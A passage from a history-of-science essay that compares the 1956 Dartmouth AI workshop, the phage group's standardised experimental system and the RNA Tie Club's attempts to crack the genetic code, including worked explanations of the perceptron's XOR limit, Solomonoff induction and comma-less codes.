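On most weekdays someone led a discussion of his work. One afternoon the group looked up "heuristic", a rule of thumb that shortens a search, in the mathematics department's dictionary. On 23 July the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby described his homeostat, a machine with four magnetic needles. Whenever a needle swung too far, the machine rewired some of its connections, repeating this until all four needles settled. Solomonoff noted that the machine had no memory, so if it learned task A and then task B, relearning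 A took as long as learning it the first time. Trenchard More noted that the time it needed grew exponentially with the number of units. McCarthy thought that speeding up such searches was the only real problem.

On 7 August McCarthy asked whether the group would take on chess as a joint project. Minsky strongly opposed it and wanted to work on geometry. Rochester preferred problems from a probability textbook but would accept chess if nobody had a better idea, and Shannon doubted that chess had much to do with artificial intelligence. They did not agree on a project. McCarthy had told the Foundation in May that they would concentrate on getting a computer to form concepts and generalisations, but that plan led to no joint work either.

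Trenchard More thought that many of the participants had influenced him. But Solomonoff wrote in his summary that the project "wasn't very suggestive" and that it had shown him "how poor most thought in this field is". The most valuable thing he got out of it was writing his own report and having copies made.

### Symbolic programs

McCarthy remembered Newell and Simon as "the stars of the show", although they stayed only a few days. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proves theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. It represents statements as strings of symbols and applies permitted operations to them, usually with several options at each step. If there were ten options each time, a search for a six-step proof would have a million possible sequences to consider. The program uses heuristics to skip those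 that look unpromising. Newell and Simon also compared its output with records of students who manipulated the same kinds of strings by rule, without understanding the underlying logic.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had worked through their program on paper before they arrived at Dartmouth. *Conjoined Twins*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes what Simon told his students six months before the workshop: "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." By the summer, as McCarthy recalled, only they and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers, could show results from a computer, while McCarthy and Minsky had theories.

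Newell and Simon's approach, now called symbolic AI, dominated the field for decades. It treated intelligence mainly as reasoning, and reasoning as a search through strings of symbols. It worked very well on textbook logic, but the results disappointed them when they extended it to other kinds of problem in a second program, the General Problem Solver.

In 1956, Solomonoff already saw the risk of concentrating on narrow problems. Most of the other participants were each working on one well-defined task, such as chess, checkers or geometry. He wanted to try many easy problems and find out what they had in common, and he complained of "a great overemphasis of difficulties peculiar to the particular set of problems worked on". In a 2005 note, he linked the preference for harder, narrower tasks to the need to impress funders, which he called the "demo to sponsor" problem. The later history of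 AI partly supports his concern. According to Communications of the ACM, lecturers and textbook writers spent generations presenting a few famous demonstrations as if they proved the value of techniques that worked only in very specific situations.

### Neural nets and the perceptron controversy

Neural nets were on the agenda from the start, and two of the four organisers had worked on them. Rochester's group at IBM was using a computer to test a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which nerve cells that are often active together form lasting groups. The group's paper and the one on the Logic Theorist both appeared in the proceedings of a symposium on information theory at MIT in September 1956.

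Minsky gave up neural nets at about this time. In 2010 he wrote that his theories of how they might learn had seemed unlikely to lead to "high-level kinds of idea", and that Solomonoff's paper on predicting strings of symbols had "completely replaced" them. If the Dartmouth project caused this change, it was one of the project's larger effects. But Minsky was writing more than fifty years later, in a memorial tribute to Solomonoff, a close friend. The two had met in 1952 and often talked in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about thinking machines, so Minsky could have picked up the idea without going to Dartmouth.

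The best-known neural net of the period was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958. His name is not on Solomonoff's list, More's longer list of people who attended or might have, or the 47-name mailing list that McCarthy drew up after the summer. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. Whenever the output is wrong, a simple rule adjusts the weights. The machine learns the solution from examples, so nobody has to program it.

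In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, proved that such machines cannot learn some simple things. The usual example is "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the weights are w₁ and w₂ and the threshold is t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be "no", so t cannot be negative. With only one input on, the answer must be "yes", so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t, and their sum must exceed 2t. With both inputs on, the answer must be "no", so the sum cannot exceed t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, and no choice of weights can meet all four conditions.

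A network with an extra layer of units between input and output can compute "exclusive or", but in 1969 researchers had no good general method for training one. Minsky and Papert suspected but did not prove that such extensions would be sterile, yet many people took their book to show that neural nets had no future.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran studied how this reading became accepted. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), he describes a controversy that was settled against neural nets in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. In a later article in *Social Studies of Science*, he attributes the "official" reading of the proofs to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had its own authorities and its own system for allocating resources. Specialists still interpreted the results differently. He argues that once a controversy closes, the losing side finds it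 harder each year to make its arguments sound plausible.

Olazaran follows sociologists who hold that technical superiority results from winning a controversy and so cannot explain the victory. This makes it hard for him to show how much the mathematics mattered by itself. The controversy reopened after researchers developed back-propagation, a method for training networks with several layers, which suggests that the lack of such a method had been a real obstacle. Still, the proofs gave no reason to stop looking for one, and institutions may well explain why so few people looked. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert objected to the popular version of the story, in which he plays a part, and compared it to a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and the other artificial.

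An analysis of citations suggests that Dartmouth did not sideline neural nets, at least not directly. Researchers cited work on neural nets more than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, and much less in the 1970s and 1980s. The organisers had made neural nets one of their seven topics, and the neglect came later, when some of the participants ran the leading laboratories. The leading AI systems today are neural networks, so the field lost time on an approach it turned out to need. How much time is hard to say, because these networks also depend on large datasets and on computers far more powerful than any available in 1969. For this approach at least, the organisers were wrong to think that machine capacity was a secondary problem.

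### What the meeting changed

Kline (2011) notes in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* that the project is the official "birthplace" of AI, but his article also contains the phrase "a piece of AI mythology". McCarthy was modest about the project. In 1987 he wrote that people who mainly worked on other problems did not take up AI, and in 2006 that the participants did not work together mainly because they had their own research agendas and "weren't much deflected from them". Newell and Simon had started their work about two years before the project, and they presented the Logic Theorist to a larger audience at MIT that September. They could have done so without the money McCarthy raised.

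A few later projects did grow out of the summer. Minsky had an idea for a program to prove theorems in plane geometry. It would first draw a diagram, then try to prove only statements that were true in it, which would avoid most dead ends. Rochester took the idea back to IBM and gave it to a new employee, Herbert Gelernter, who had a working program by 1959. McCarthy took from Newell, Shaw and Simon the idea of storing formulas as linked lists. He disliked their programming language, so he suggested a different one for Gelernter's project. The shortcomings of that second language led him in 1958 to design Lisp, which AI researchers used for decades. McCarthy might have learned of list processing anyway, because Newell and Simon had described it in a paper, but he remembered both the idea and his reaction to it as part of that summer.

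Newell, Simon, McCarthy and Minsky later founded the three leading American centres of AI research, at Carnegie, MIT and Stanford. They were also four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Their success is weaker evidence of the meeting's influence than it may seem, because McCarthy had picked people who were already doing the work. He and Minsky had worked together in Shannon's group in 1952, and he had visited Newell and Simon at Carnegie to discuss their program before they agreed to come. McCarthy also pointed out that a fuller history would include the "also-rans", whose ideas failed and who dropped out.

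The name probably had more effect than the discussions. McCarthy recalled that when he and Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at MIT in 1958, they met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare". Mitchell, in *Symbols versus Cybernetics*, thinks the meeting distinguished AI from related efforts and defined its main areas, but McCarthy had chosen the name, and the organisers had listed the topics, a year before anyone arrived. The field did not depend on the name, either. Newell and Simon did very well while calling their work "complex information processing" for several more years, and British researchers got their own start in 1958 at a symposium on the "Mechanisation of Thought Processes".

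Money mattered more than the workshop. The historian Jonnie Penn argues in *Animo nullius* that corporate and military investment after the war sustained the early American theorists and expanded their influence. McCarthy, who had little patience with sociological histories of AI, largely agreed about the funding. He thought AI would have grown much more slowly if its researchers had needed to persuade committees of physicists, biologists and psychologists. Instead they got support from ARPA, a new defence research agency with new money. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, considered AI relevant to military command systems and hardly consulted other scientists. None of this money came from the Rockefeller Foundation, and Licklider's reasons for spending it had little to do with Dartmouth.

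In his thesis, *Inventing Intelligence*, Penn also argues that Minsky's 1961 paper "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence" set the direction of research for the next two decades. Dartmouth may deserve a little of the credit for the paper, because Minsky wrote a forerunner of it there in July 1956. But he had five more years to revise it, and by 1961 he was at MIT.

Solomonoff's notebooks contain the clearest record of an idea that grew out of the discussions, and it concerns an approach that most of the field then ignored. He wanted machines to learn by induction, which means predicting what comes next from what they have already seen. He wrote 175 pages about this during the summer and gave two talks. McCarthy thought that probabilities would make the search far too large. But when Solomonoff asked him how to continue a long sequence of symbols that described events in the world, McCarthy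 had an answer the next day. He said that if you were wandering through an old house and found a computer that had printed exactly your sequence and was about to print one more symbol, you would bet that the symbol would be right. Solomonoff told this story in 1997, but he had also written a long note about the idea in July 1956, commenting that it "may, indeed, work".

Many different programs could print the same sequence. Solomonoff's solution, which he found in 1960 and published in full in 1964, was to count them all but give more weight to the shorter ones. A program p that is |p| binary digits long contributes 2^−|p|, so the probability of a sequence x is

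P(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

The sum runs over all programs whose output begins with x, except those that merely add unused digits to another program. A program of 10 digits contributes 1/1,024, and one of 20 digits about a millionth, so simple explanations count the most. To predict the next symbol, one compares P for each possible continuation. No computer can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method exists for identifying which programs will run forever without printing anything more. The theory still became a foundation of algorithmic information theory, a new branch of mathematics.

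Solomonoff's paper had much less effect on AI. McCarthy meant to put it in the proceedings of the September symposium but missed the deadline, so Solomonoff handed out copies there. Calvin Mooers, who worked on information retrieval, liked the paper enough to get a government contract and hire him. The job gave Solomonoff an income but no students or laboratory. Grace Solomonoff (2026) writes in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* that logic-based programs had immediate uses and suited the computers of the time, while researchers largely ignored probabilistic programs. By 2006, when Solomonoff returned to Dartmouth for the fiftieth anniversary, opinion had changed. Eugene Charniak, who worked on programs that process language, told the meeting that statistics had taken over his subject "because it works."

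## The phage group and its shared experimental system, from 1941

In the summer of 1941 two émigrés, the German physicist Max Delbrück and the Italian microbiologist Salvador Luria, worked together at Cold Spring Harbor, a biological laboratory on Long Island. The phage group that formed around them helped to found molecular biology, which explains living processes by the structure and behaviour of large molecules. Its members agreed on what to experiment with, which the Macy and Dartmouth participants never did.

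### Why they chose phage

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. Each particle is about half protein and half nucleic acid. A single particle infects a bacterium, and about half an hour later the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new particles. In 1922 the geneticist H. J. Muller suggested phage as the simplest possible model for studying how genes behave.

Delbrück came to genetics from physics. In Copenhagen he had studied with Niels Bohr, who wondered whether biology held a paradox like the one in atomic physics, where light behaves as waves or as particles but no experiment shows both at once. Bohr suggested that one could perhaps observe an organism as a living thing or as a collection of molecules, but not as both. Delbrück took up biology to find out. In 1937 he went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to learn fruit-fly genetics, but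 found its jargon too difficult. After missing a seminar on phage by the biologist Emory Ellis, he went to ask Ellis about it. Ellis showed him plaques, the clear spots that appear on a layer of bacteria wherever a single virus particle has multiplied. By counting plaques, Delbrück could count particles too small to see. William Hayes (1993) reports in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* that Delbrück recalled this as like experimenting on "something like atoms in biology".

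He and Ellis then worked out how many phage particles one infected cell releases. They diluted an infected culture so far that most of their samples contained no infected cell. If samples contain m infected cells on average, then by chance a share e^−m of them will have none and a share m × e^−m will have exactly one. At m = 0.3, 74% of samples have none, 22% have one and 4% have more, so any phage that later appeared in a sample had probably come from a single cell.

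Delbrück met Luria at the end of 1940. Luria later said they were probably the only two people who cared about phage as a route to molecular biology. Both had chosen phage before they met, so the summers at Cold Spring Harbor gave them time to work together rather than a subject. In 1943 they published an experiment that settled an old dispute.

When phage attacks a culture, a few bacteria usually survive and pass their resistance on. Many biologists thought that contact with the phage made them resistant. Luria suspected that they were mutants that were already resistant. To test this, he planned to grow many separate cultures from a few cells each and then expose them all to phage. If contact causes resistance in a small, fixed share of cells, the cultures should differ only by chance. With an average of ten survivors, most would have between about four and sixteen. If resistance comes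 from mutation, it can arise at any time during growth. A mutant that arises ten divisions before the end leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024 resistant descendants, whereas one that arises at the last division leaves one. Most cultures should then have few survivors, and a handful should have a great many. Delbrück sent Luria the full mathematical theory within two weeks, and the experiments clearly supported mutation.

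### The phage treaty

Until 1944, most researchers used phages and bacteria that they had isolated themselves. In 1933, for example, Georges Dreyer and Margaret Campbell-Renton reported that the number of plaques depended on dilution in a complicated way, but in 1939 Ellis and Delbrück found that the number was proportional to the concentration of phage. The two pairs had used different bacteria, phages and techniques, so either result could have been wrong, or both could have been right for the material used.

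Delbrück negotiated an agreement to end this, which the group called the phage treaty. Members would concentrate on seven phages, numbered T1 to T7. All seven infect strain B of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, so researchers could also standardise the host. Delbrück insisted on precisely standardised techniques too. With the virus, host and procedure fixed, a difference between two laboratories' results meant that someone had either made a mistake or found something new.

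Sharing a host also let researchers infect one bacterium with two different phages and see what came out. In 1946 Delbrück and W. T. Bailey found that phages in such a cell exchange hereditary traits. Alfred Hershey, a microbiologist in St. Louis who had joined the group three years earlier, independently found the same thing. About ten years later, this discovery led to a detailed genetic map of the inside of a gene.

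The agreement also meant starting again. According to *Delbruck*, a profile in Caltech's magazine *Engineering and Science*, Delbrück and Luria set aside other people's findings from the previous 25 years. That was hard on earlier phage researchers, but it spared newcomers from deciding which of many conflicting reports to believe.

### The course at Cold Spring Harbor

Delbrück returned to Cold Spring Harbor nearly every summer, and others came to experiment and talk. In 1945 he started a course there with the support of the laboratory's director, Milislav Demerec, who had switched from studying fruit flies to studying bacteria and phages. The course ran every year for 26 years, and Delbrück was the main teacher for the first three.

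Applicants for the first course had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, some calculus, and the properties of exponential functions. Researchers needed these skills to count plaques after repeated dilutions and to reason about chance, as in the experiments with Ellis and Luria. Applicants did not need to know chemistry, although the course was meant for biochemists as well as biologists and physicists, and the Danish biochemist Herman Kalckar attended.

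The students ranged from recent PhDs to Leo Szilard, already an eminent physicist when he took the course in 1947. Of the about 130 people who attended in the first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Hayes, a bacterial geneticist and friend of Delbrück's, concludes only that the course must have confirmed their interest. His caution is sensible, because people who give up part of a summer to study phage are more likely than most to continue. But the course taught newcomers the group's methods, and according to the Caltech profile, nobody counted as a phage biologist without having taken it.

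Until 1953, the group drew recruits from the physical and biological sciences in about equal numbers. Physicists came partly because of the course and partly because of *What Is Life?*, a short book by the physicist Erwin Schrödinger that presented Delbrück's early model of the gene and predicted that biology would reveal new laws of physics. Hayes thinks the book attracted many of them. Seymour Cohen, a biochemist who worked on phage at the time, thought it contributed little even to the field's early development. But it did influence James Watson, a biology student who later became Luria's graduate student. Watson said he was drawn by the "legendary figure" of Delbrück, whom he had read about in the book.

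### Mullins's four stages

Nicholas Mullins, one of the sociologists who had attended Price's conference on scientific specialties, made the phage group his main example of how a specialty grows. In *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972) and a book on American sociology the following year, he described four stages, distinguished by the ties between researchers. He recorded whether two people seriously discussed current research, published together, worked in the same laboratory, or were teacher and student.

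In the normal stage there are few such ties. Two or more established scientists have begun to see a problem in the same new way, but they may not know each other and are not training students to work on it. Delbrück and Luria were in roughly this position before they met. In the network stage, pairs and trios communicate regularly and recruit others, and fewer people work on the problem alone. Delbrück, Luria and Hershey formed such a trio from 1943. Mullins thought a group gets no further without some success in research.

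A cluster forms when the members begin to see themselves as a group, often with a name, and gather with their students at one or a few institutions. Caltech fits this description after Delbrück returned there in 1947. Finally, successful students take jobs elsewhere, and the cluster becomes a specialty, with regular training and recruitment into recognised posts. The members may then share a general view of the field without knowing one another.

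The scheme describes the phage group quite well, except that the course came too early. Regular training began in 1945, and two years later only eight people attended the group's first meeting, in Nashville. The course probably helped to create the cluster that, under the scheme, should have come first. But there were hardly any posts for phage biologists in 1945, so training alone did not yet make the group a specialty in Mullins's sense.

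Harvey also objects that Mullins presented his model as a general one but supported it with only a few unsystematic illustrations beyond the phage group. He adds that Mullins claimed to build on Kuhn but said little about the anomalies and crises that drive Kuhn's revolutions, and that he treated access to money as an outside condition without asking how some groups come to have it. The Rockefeller Foundation played a large part in the phage group's access to money. It paid for Delbrück's first years in America, and then for half his salary at Vanderbilt University on condition that he had half his time free for biology.

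### The phages that kill and the phages that wait

The T phages generally kill the bacteria they infect. Other phages can lie dormant in their host, a state called lysogeny, and each time the bacterium divides, both daughters inherit the virus. Occasionally a cell bursts and releases phage, while its neighbours, which carry the same dormant virus, are immune to it. Because the dormant virus behaves like one of its host's genes, lysogeny was clearly relevant to a group that wanted to understand the gene. But Bertani (2004) points out in *Lysogeny at Mid-Twentieth Century* that it could not be studied with the T phages.

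Delbrück did not believe that lysogeny existed. Neither did most other microbiologists, according to *The Contributions* (Loison, Gayon and Burian, 2017), a history of the subject at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. It was difficult to show that a culture was free of ordinary phage, so sceptics could always attribute apparent lysogeny to contamination. But the group had reason to know the argument for lysogeny, because Luria had worked in Paris before he came to America with Eugène Wollman, the main defender of the idea that bacteria carry the virus as a hereditary particle. The two had published together on phage in 1940.

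André Lwoff, a colleague of Wollman's, settled the matter in 1949. He and his assistant Antoinette Gutmann kept single bacteria in tiny drops of liquid under a microscope and moved one daughter to a fresh drop each time a bacterium divided. After 19 generations, the last bacterium could still produce phage. If its ancestor had merely carried ordinary phage particles on its surface and shared them among its descendants, it would have needed at least 2¹⁹, or 524,288, of them. That was impossible, so the bacteria had to inherit the ability to make phage. Lwoff also wanted to know what triggers phage production. After a month of testing chemicals without success, his group tried ultraviolet light. *Lysogenic Induction* reports that almost the whole culture burst, releasing hundreds of phages per cell.

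The treaty and Delbrück's scepticism probably delayed research on lysogeny by some years, but they were not the main obstacle. Lwoff's experiments came only five years after the treaty, and biologists had argued about lysogeny for about twenty years before it. The German occupation did more damage to the research. In 1943 the occupiers deported Wollman and his wife and collaborator, Elisabeth, to Auschwitz, where they died. The American group might have taken up the problem in their place, but it lacked the right phages, and its leader, Delbrück, did not think there was a problem to solve.

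Lwoff denied that he had set out to prove Delbrück wrong. In a 1988 memoir he gave other reasons, including a conference in Paris in June 1948 that had made him realise the subject was important. He had helped to organise it, and Delbrück was one of the speakers. Lwoff also worked differently from the phage group. He was uneasy with statistics and preferred to watch individual cells, so the admission test at Cold Spring Harbor would not have selected for his talents.

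Loison and colleagues suggest another reason why the answer came from Paris. French biologists had long believed that organisms can inherit acquired characters, a view that Luria and Delbrück's 1943 experiment had done much to discredit for bacteria. The French were mostly wrong, but a bacterium that catches a virus and passes it on to its descendants does look like an example of such inheritance, so their tradition kept them interested in a phenomenon that others dismissed. Fleck would have called these two thought styles, each with its own blind spot.

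After Lwoff's success, the Americans quickly changed their minds. By 1951 Delbrück and Jean Weigle, a physicist from Geneva, were publishing on a dormant phage called lambda. It came from K12, a different strain of *E. coli* that was not part of the treaty.

### The biochemists and the structural school

The group was also slow to take an interest in what genes are made of. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues at the Rockefeller Institute published good evidence that DNA could transfer a hereditary trait from one type of bacterium to another. Delbrück and Luria already knew about the work, had visited Avery and admired him. But the result concerned a single trait in one species, and most scientists thought DNA was too repetitive to carry complex information. Luria later gave another reason, saying that he and Delbrück were not thinking biochemically and were probably, in part unconsciously,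 "reacting negatively to biochemistry".

Hershey and Martha Chase brought DNA to the group's attention in 1952. They labelled the protein of a T phage with radioactive sulphur and its DNA with radioactive phosphorus, and found that the DNA entered the bacterium while most of the protein stayed outside. Hayes considers this experiment less rigorous than Avery's. Phage researchers may have found it more persuasive because it used their own material, although Cohen (1975), in *The Origins of Molecular Biology*, recalls that most of them hesitated over it too.

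In 1966 members of the group published *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*, a collection of essays for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday. John Kendrew, a Cambridge chemist who had worked out the structure of the protein myoglobin, reviewed it in *How molecular biology started* (Kendrew, 1967). He objected that the field had a second origin in the structural school, which used X-rays to find the shapes of large molecules. The dates support him. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation used the name "molecular biology" for a research programme in 1938, as Olby (1990) notes in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, and in the same decade William Astbury's laboratory at Leeds took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids. Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 proposal of the double helix structure of DNA depended on both traditions. Watson came from the phage group, and the evidence about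 DNA's shape came from X-rays.

Biochemists had their own complaint about histories of the field, including those by non-members. Cohen's article reviews an earlier book by Olby, a professional historian, which Cohen thought gave an inadequate and sometimes inaccurate account of phage biochemistry. In Cohen's view, phage biochemistry had prepared Watson and many others to accept DNA as the genetic material. He also pointed out that all three laboratories competing to find DNA's structure had overlooked or ignored the proportions of its four bases, which Erwin Chargaff had published about two years before the double helix. Cohen had a personal stake in the argument because he had reported an early version of Chargaff's result himself. Only the Cambridge team included a member of the phage group, Watson, so the group cannot have been solely to blame for the neglect of biochemistry.

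The structural school was also sometimes ungenerous to biochemists. In 1968 a British working group set up at Kendrew's urging recommended more money for molecular biology, which outraged some members of the Biochemical Society. The society replied that molecular biology was part of biochemistry. One biochemist described molecular biologists as practising biochemistry "without a licence".

### What the treaty left open

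The best argument for the treaty is that it standardized what researchers used without dictating their findings. Delbrück had hoped for a paradox that would require new physics, and as late as 1949 he was still telling audiences that gene copying might provide one. His group's experiments did not support this idea. When Watson wrote to him about the double helix, which suggested how ordinary chemistry could copy a gene, Delbrück thought it was obviously right. He told Bohr that it equalled the discovery of the atomic nucleus.

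Experiments by other members surprised him too. In 1946 he admitted that he had failed to find a way to count the phages inside an infected cell. A. H. Doermann, his first recruit at Vanderbilt, later did it by breaking cells open at intervals. Doermann found no infectious phage at all for about the first 12 minutes after infection, not even the one that had entered. After that the number rose in a straight line. It should have kept doubling if phages multiplied by splitting, as bacteria do, so the cell seemed to be making parts and assembling them.

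This differs from the Macy conferences, which Delbrück attended once and despised, and where nobody had an experiment that could decide between Köhler and McCulloch. But an experiment can only correct beliefs about what it can show, and even careful work with T phages would not have changed Delbrück's mind about lysogeny. Bertani, who worked on lysogeny himself, thinks that restricting materials and techniques helps laboratories and generations build on one another's results, but that too much restriction stifles new areas and delays some discoveries. In the phage group's case, the harm was limited because the treaty was voluntary and the Pasteur Institute kept working on other phages. The two groups also stayed in touch. Lwoff had met the Americans at Cold Spring Harbor in 1946, and Wollman's son Élie went from Lwoff's laboratory to Delbrück's.

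Delbrück's later work offers a rough comparison. In the early 1950s he decided that phage research was in good hands and began studying the senses. He again chose a simple organism, *Phycomyces*, a fungus whose stalks grow towards light, and again recruited mainly physicists. From the mid-1960s he held eight workshops on it at Cold Spring Harbor, which each lasted about two months and together drew more than 100 people. By the time he died in 1981, nobody had made a major breakthrough in explaining how the fungus turns light into a response, though Hayes adds that the same was true of other organisms. *Phycomyces* was much harder to breed for genetic experiments than phage. One of Delbrück's colleagues thought the group should have developed the fungus's genetics and biochemistry sooner, because the early work had produced many models but little strong evidence for them.

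## The RNA Tie Club and the genetic code, 1954–1961

The RNA Tie Club was a closed circle of scientists who exchanged ideas about the genetic code through letters, privately copied notes and visits, but never met as a group. Although it was not a workshop, the physicist George Gamow chose its members much as an organiser chooses a workshop's guests, and his choice decided who saw unfinished ideas first. The club also allows a test that the Macy and Dartmouth meetings do not, because its members proposed exact answers to a problem and experiments later showed which answers were right.

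### Gamow's friends

Gamow had helped develop the Big Bang theory and had no experience in biology. He wrote to Watson and Crick in July 1953, soon after they published the double helix, and started the club the following year. It had twenty places, one for each of the amino acids that cells use to build proteins. Each member was to get a tie and a pin with the name of an amino acid. Gamow was alanine and Crick was tyrosine. Watson was the club's official Optimist and Crick its Pessimist. The first official circular, which survives in Gamow's *Correspondence* with Watson, had the motto "Do or die, or don't try".

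In the 1993 Web of Stories interview *George Gamow and the RNA Tie Club*, Crick said that the members were simply Gamow's friends. Some worked on the problem and others had no particular connection with it. In *The RNA Tie Club*, an interview recorded a year later, Brenner said that Nicholas Metropolis belonged because he worked on computers at Los Alamos and Gamow hoped to crack the code with them. The physicists Edward Teller and Richard Feynman were members, as was Max Delbrück of the phage group. Gamow also chose several biochemists, including Alexander Dounce and Erwin Chargaff, but not Paul Zamecnik, whose Boston laboratory led the experimental research on how cells make proteins.

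### Four bases and twenty amino acids

A protein is a chain of amino acids of about twenty kinds. DNA is a chain of four kinds of units, the bases A, C, G and T, and the related molecule RNA has U in place of T. The coding problem was to work out how the order of the bases determines the order of the amino acids. Single bases could specify only four amino acids, and pairs only 4 × 4 = 16. Groups of three, or triplets, are therefore the shortest that could specify all twenty, but there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them.

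Biochemists had studied how cells put amino acids in order since at least the 1940s, as Stegmann (2016) notes in *'Genetic Coding' Reconsidered*, and some already suspected that nucleic acids served as templates. Gamow turned the question into a puzzle about numbers. He proposed that amino acids fit into diamond-shaped cavities along the double helix, each with one base at the top, one at the bottom and a pair across the middle. In DNA, A pairs only with T, and C only with G. Gamow assumed that swapping the two middle bases, or the top and bottom ones, doesn't change the kind of cavity. That leaves 2 possible middle pairs and 10 combinations of top and bottom bases, which makes 20 kinds of cavity.

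According to Roth in *Deciphering the Genetic Code*, Gamow had a list of 25 common amino acids and kept the first 20. Watson and Crick found embarrassing mistakes in the list and wrote their own list of 20. They had no good biochemical reason for stopping at 20, but their list turned out to be right.

The cavity model did not last long. Neighbouring cavities share bases, so changing one base should change at least two adjacent amino acids, but the insulin of two species can differ in just one. Gamow kept looking for alternatives. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* describes how he and the biologist Martynas Yčas ran hundreds of hours of simulations on MANIAC, a Los Alamos computer built for weapons research. In 1954 they tried to save codes in which the triplets overlap. In 1955 they tested whether triplets that don't overlap would produce amino acids in the proportions found in real proteins.

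Sydney Brenner, a South African biologist and club member, ruled out the overlapping codes, including Gamow's, in a note he circulated in 1956. If each triplet shares two bases with the next, only four different triplets can follow it. An amino acid with more than four different neighbours on one side must therefore have more than one triplet. Brenner went through the known protein sequences by hand and found that an overlapping code would need at least 70 triplets, six more than the 64 that exist. Wellcome Collection's *The RNA Tie Club* lists his paper among the publications that came out of the club's discussions.

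### The adaptor hypothesis

In his first note for the club, *On Degenerate Templates and the Adaptor Hypothesis* (Crick, 1955), Crick criticised the idea that amino acids fit into cavities in DNA. He could not see how DNA or RNA could recognise an amino acid directly. Valine and leucine, for example, differ only slightly in shape, and a nucleic acid has no surfaces that could distinguish them. It does have a specific pattern of hydrogen bonds, the weak links that hold paired bases together. Crick therefore proposed that a special enzyme joins each amino acid to a small adaptor molecule, which then pairs with the bases of the template. He expected about twenty adaptors and twenty enzymes. The adaptors exist, and biologists now call them transfer RNA.

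Crick's adaptor hypothesis was the best idea in any club note, but Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, finds that it had almost no immediate effect because so few people received the note. Watson did receive it, and replied, "Dislike adapters." In April 1955 Gamow and Dounce discussed the code at a symposium in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where Zamecnik also spoke, and nobody mentioned the adaptors.

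Zamecnik and his colleague Mahlon Hoagland were by then on their way to finding the adaptors. They took cell extracts apart to see which components were needed to make protein, without any theory of what they would find. By the end of 1956 they had discovered a small RNA that carries amino acids. Hoagland first heard of Crick's hypothesis when Watson visited and told him how to interpret his own results. He remembered resenting this but seeing that Watson was right.

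Privacy cannot fully explain this delay, because Crick presented the hypothesis twice in 1956. According to Brenner's much later account, biochemists in London objected to it in February. In June, Crick and Zamecnik both attended a Gordon conference in New Hampshire. Zamecnik spoke about RNA and protein synthesis on the third day and left before Crick's talk. Crick either missed Zamecnik's talk or didn't see what it implied. Fry thinks the divide between molecular biologists and biochemists mattered more than bad luck. Molecular biologists were interested in codes and information, whereas biochemists wanted to isolate molecules and find out what they did.

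When the two sides did start talking, Crick's theory misled the experimenters for a while. He expected an adaptor to be only about three bases long, but Zamecnik's measurements put transfer RNA at about sixty. Crick decided transfer RNA must be raw material that enzymes cut into smaller adaptors. The Boston laboratory looked for the pieces for about two years, and Hoagland reported in late 1960 that he had found no evidence of them.

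### The comma-less code

If triplets do not overlap, a cell needs some way to identify where each one begins. The sequence AGUCCA could be read as AGU followed by CCA, but starting one base late would give GUC. In *Comma-less Codes* (May 1956), Crick, Griffith and Orgel considered two solutions. The cell might start at one end of the chain and read the bases in threes. Or the code might be built so that only the correct reading makes sense, which would make punctuation unnecessary. They had no evidence for or against the first possibility, so they worked out the second.

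They supposed that some triplets stand for amino acids and the rest are nonsense. Amino acids can follow one another in any order, so every triplet that straddles any two meaningful ones must be nonsense. They then asked how many amino acids such a code could specify.

Four of the 64 triplets are ruled out immediately: AAA, CCC, GGG and UUU. If AAA stood for an amino acid, two in a row would give AAAAAA, and a reader could find AAA starting at any of the first four bases.

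The other 60 triplets form 20 groups of three whose members are rotations of one another, such as AGU, GUA and UAG. If AGU codes for an amino acid, two of that amino acid in a row are written AGUAGU. That sequence also contains GUA, starting at the second base, and UAG, starting at the third, so both must be nonsense. Each group can therefore supply at most one meaningful triplet, for a maximum of 20.

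This shows only that a code cannot have more than 20 meaningful triplets. Crick and colleagues also gave a rule that produces exactly 20. They put the bases in the order A, C, G, U and gave a triplet a meaning if its middle base came later than its first and no earlier than its third. The middle base cannot be A, because nothing comes before A. If it is C, the first must be A and the third can be A or C, which gives 2 triplets. If it is G, there are 2 choices for the first and 3 for the third, which gives 6. If it is U, there are 3 choices for the first and 4 for the third, which gives 12. The total is 2 + 6 + 12 = 20.

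The rule also prevents misreading. Starting one base late gives the middle and last bases of one triplet and the first base of the next. This breaks the first half of the rule, because the middle base of a triplet never comes earlier in the ordering than the last. Starting two bases late gives the last base of one triplet and the first two of the next. This breaks the other half, because the first base of a triplet always comes earlier in the ordering than the middle one.

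The scheme explained both how a cell finds its place in the sequence and why there are 20 amino acids, but the paper presented it cautiously. The first page carried a warning from Francis Bacon that "the subtlety of nature is greater many times than the subtlety of argument". The paper ended by saying that the idea might have some biological importance, "but in any case it makes a nice problem."

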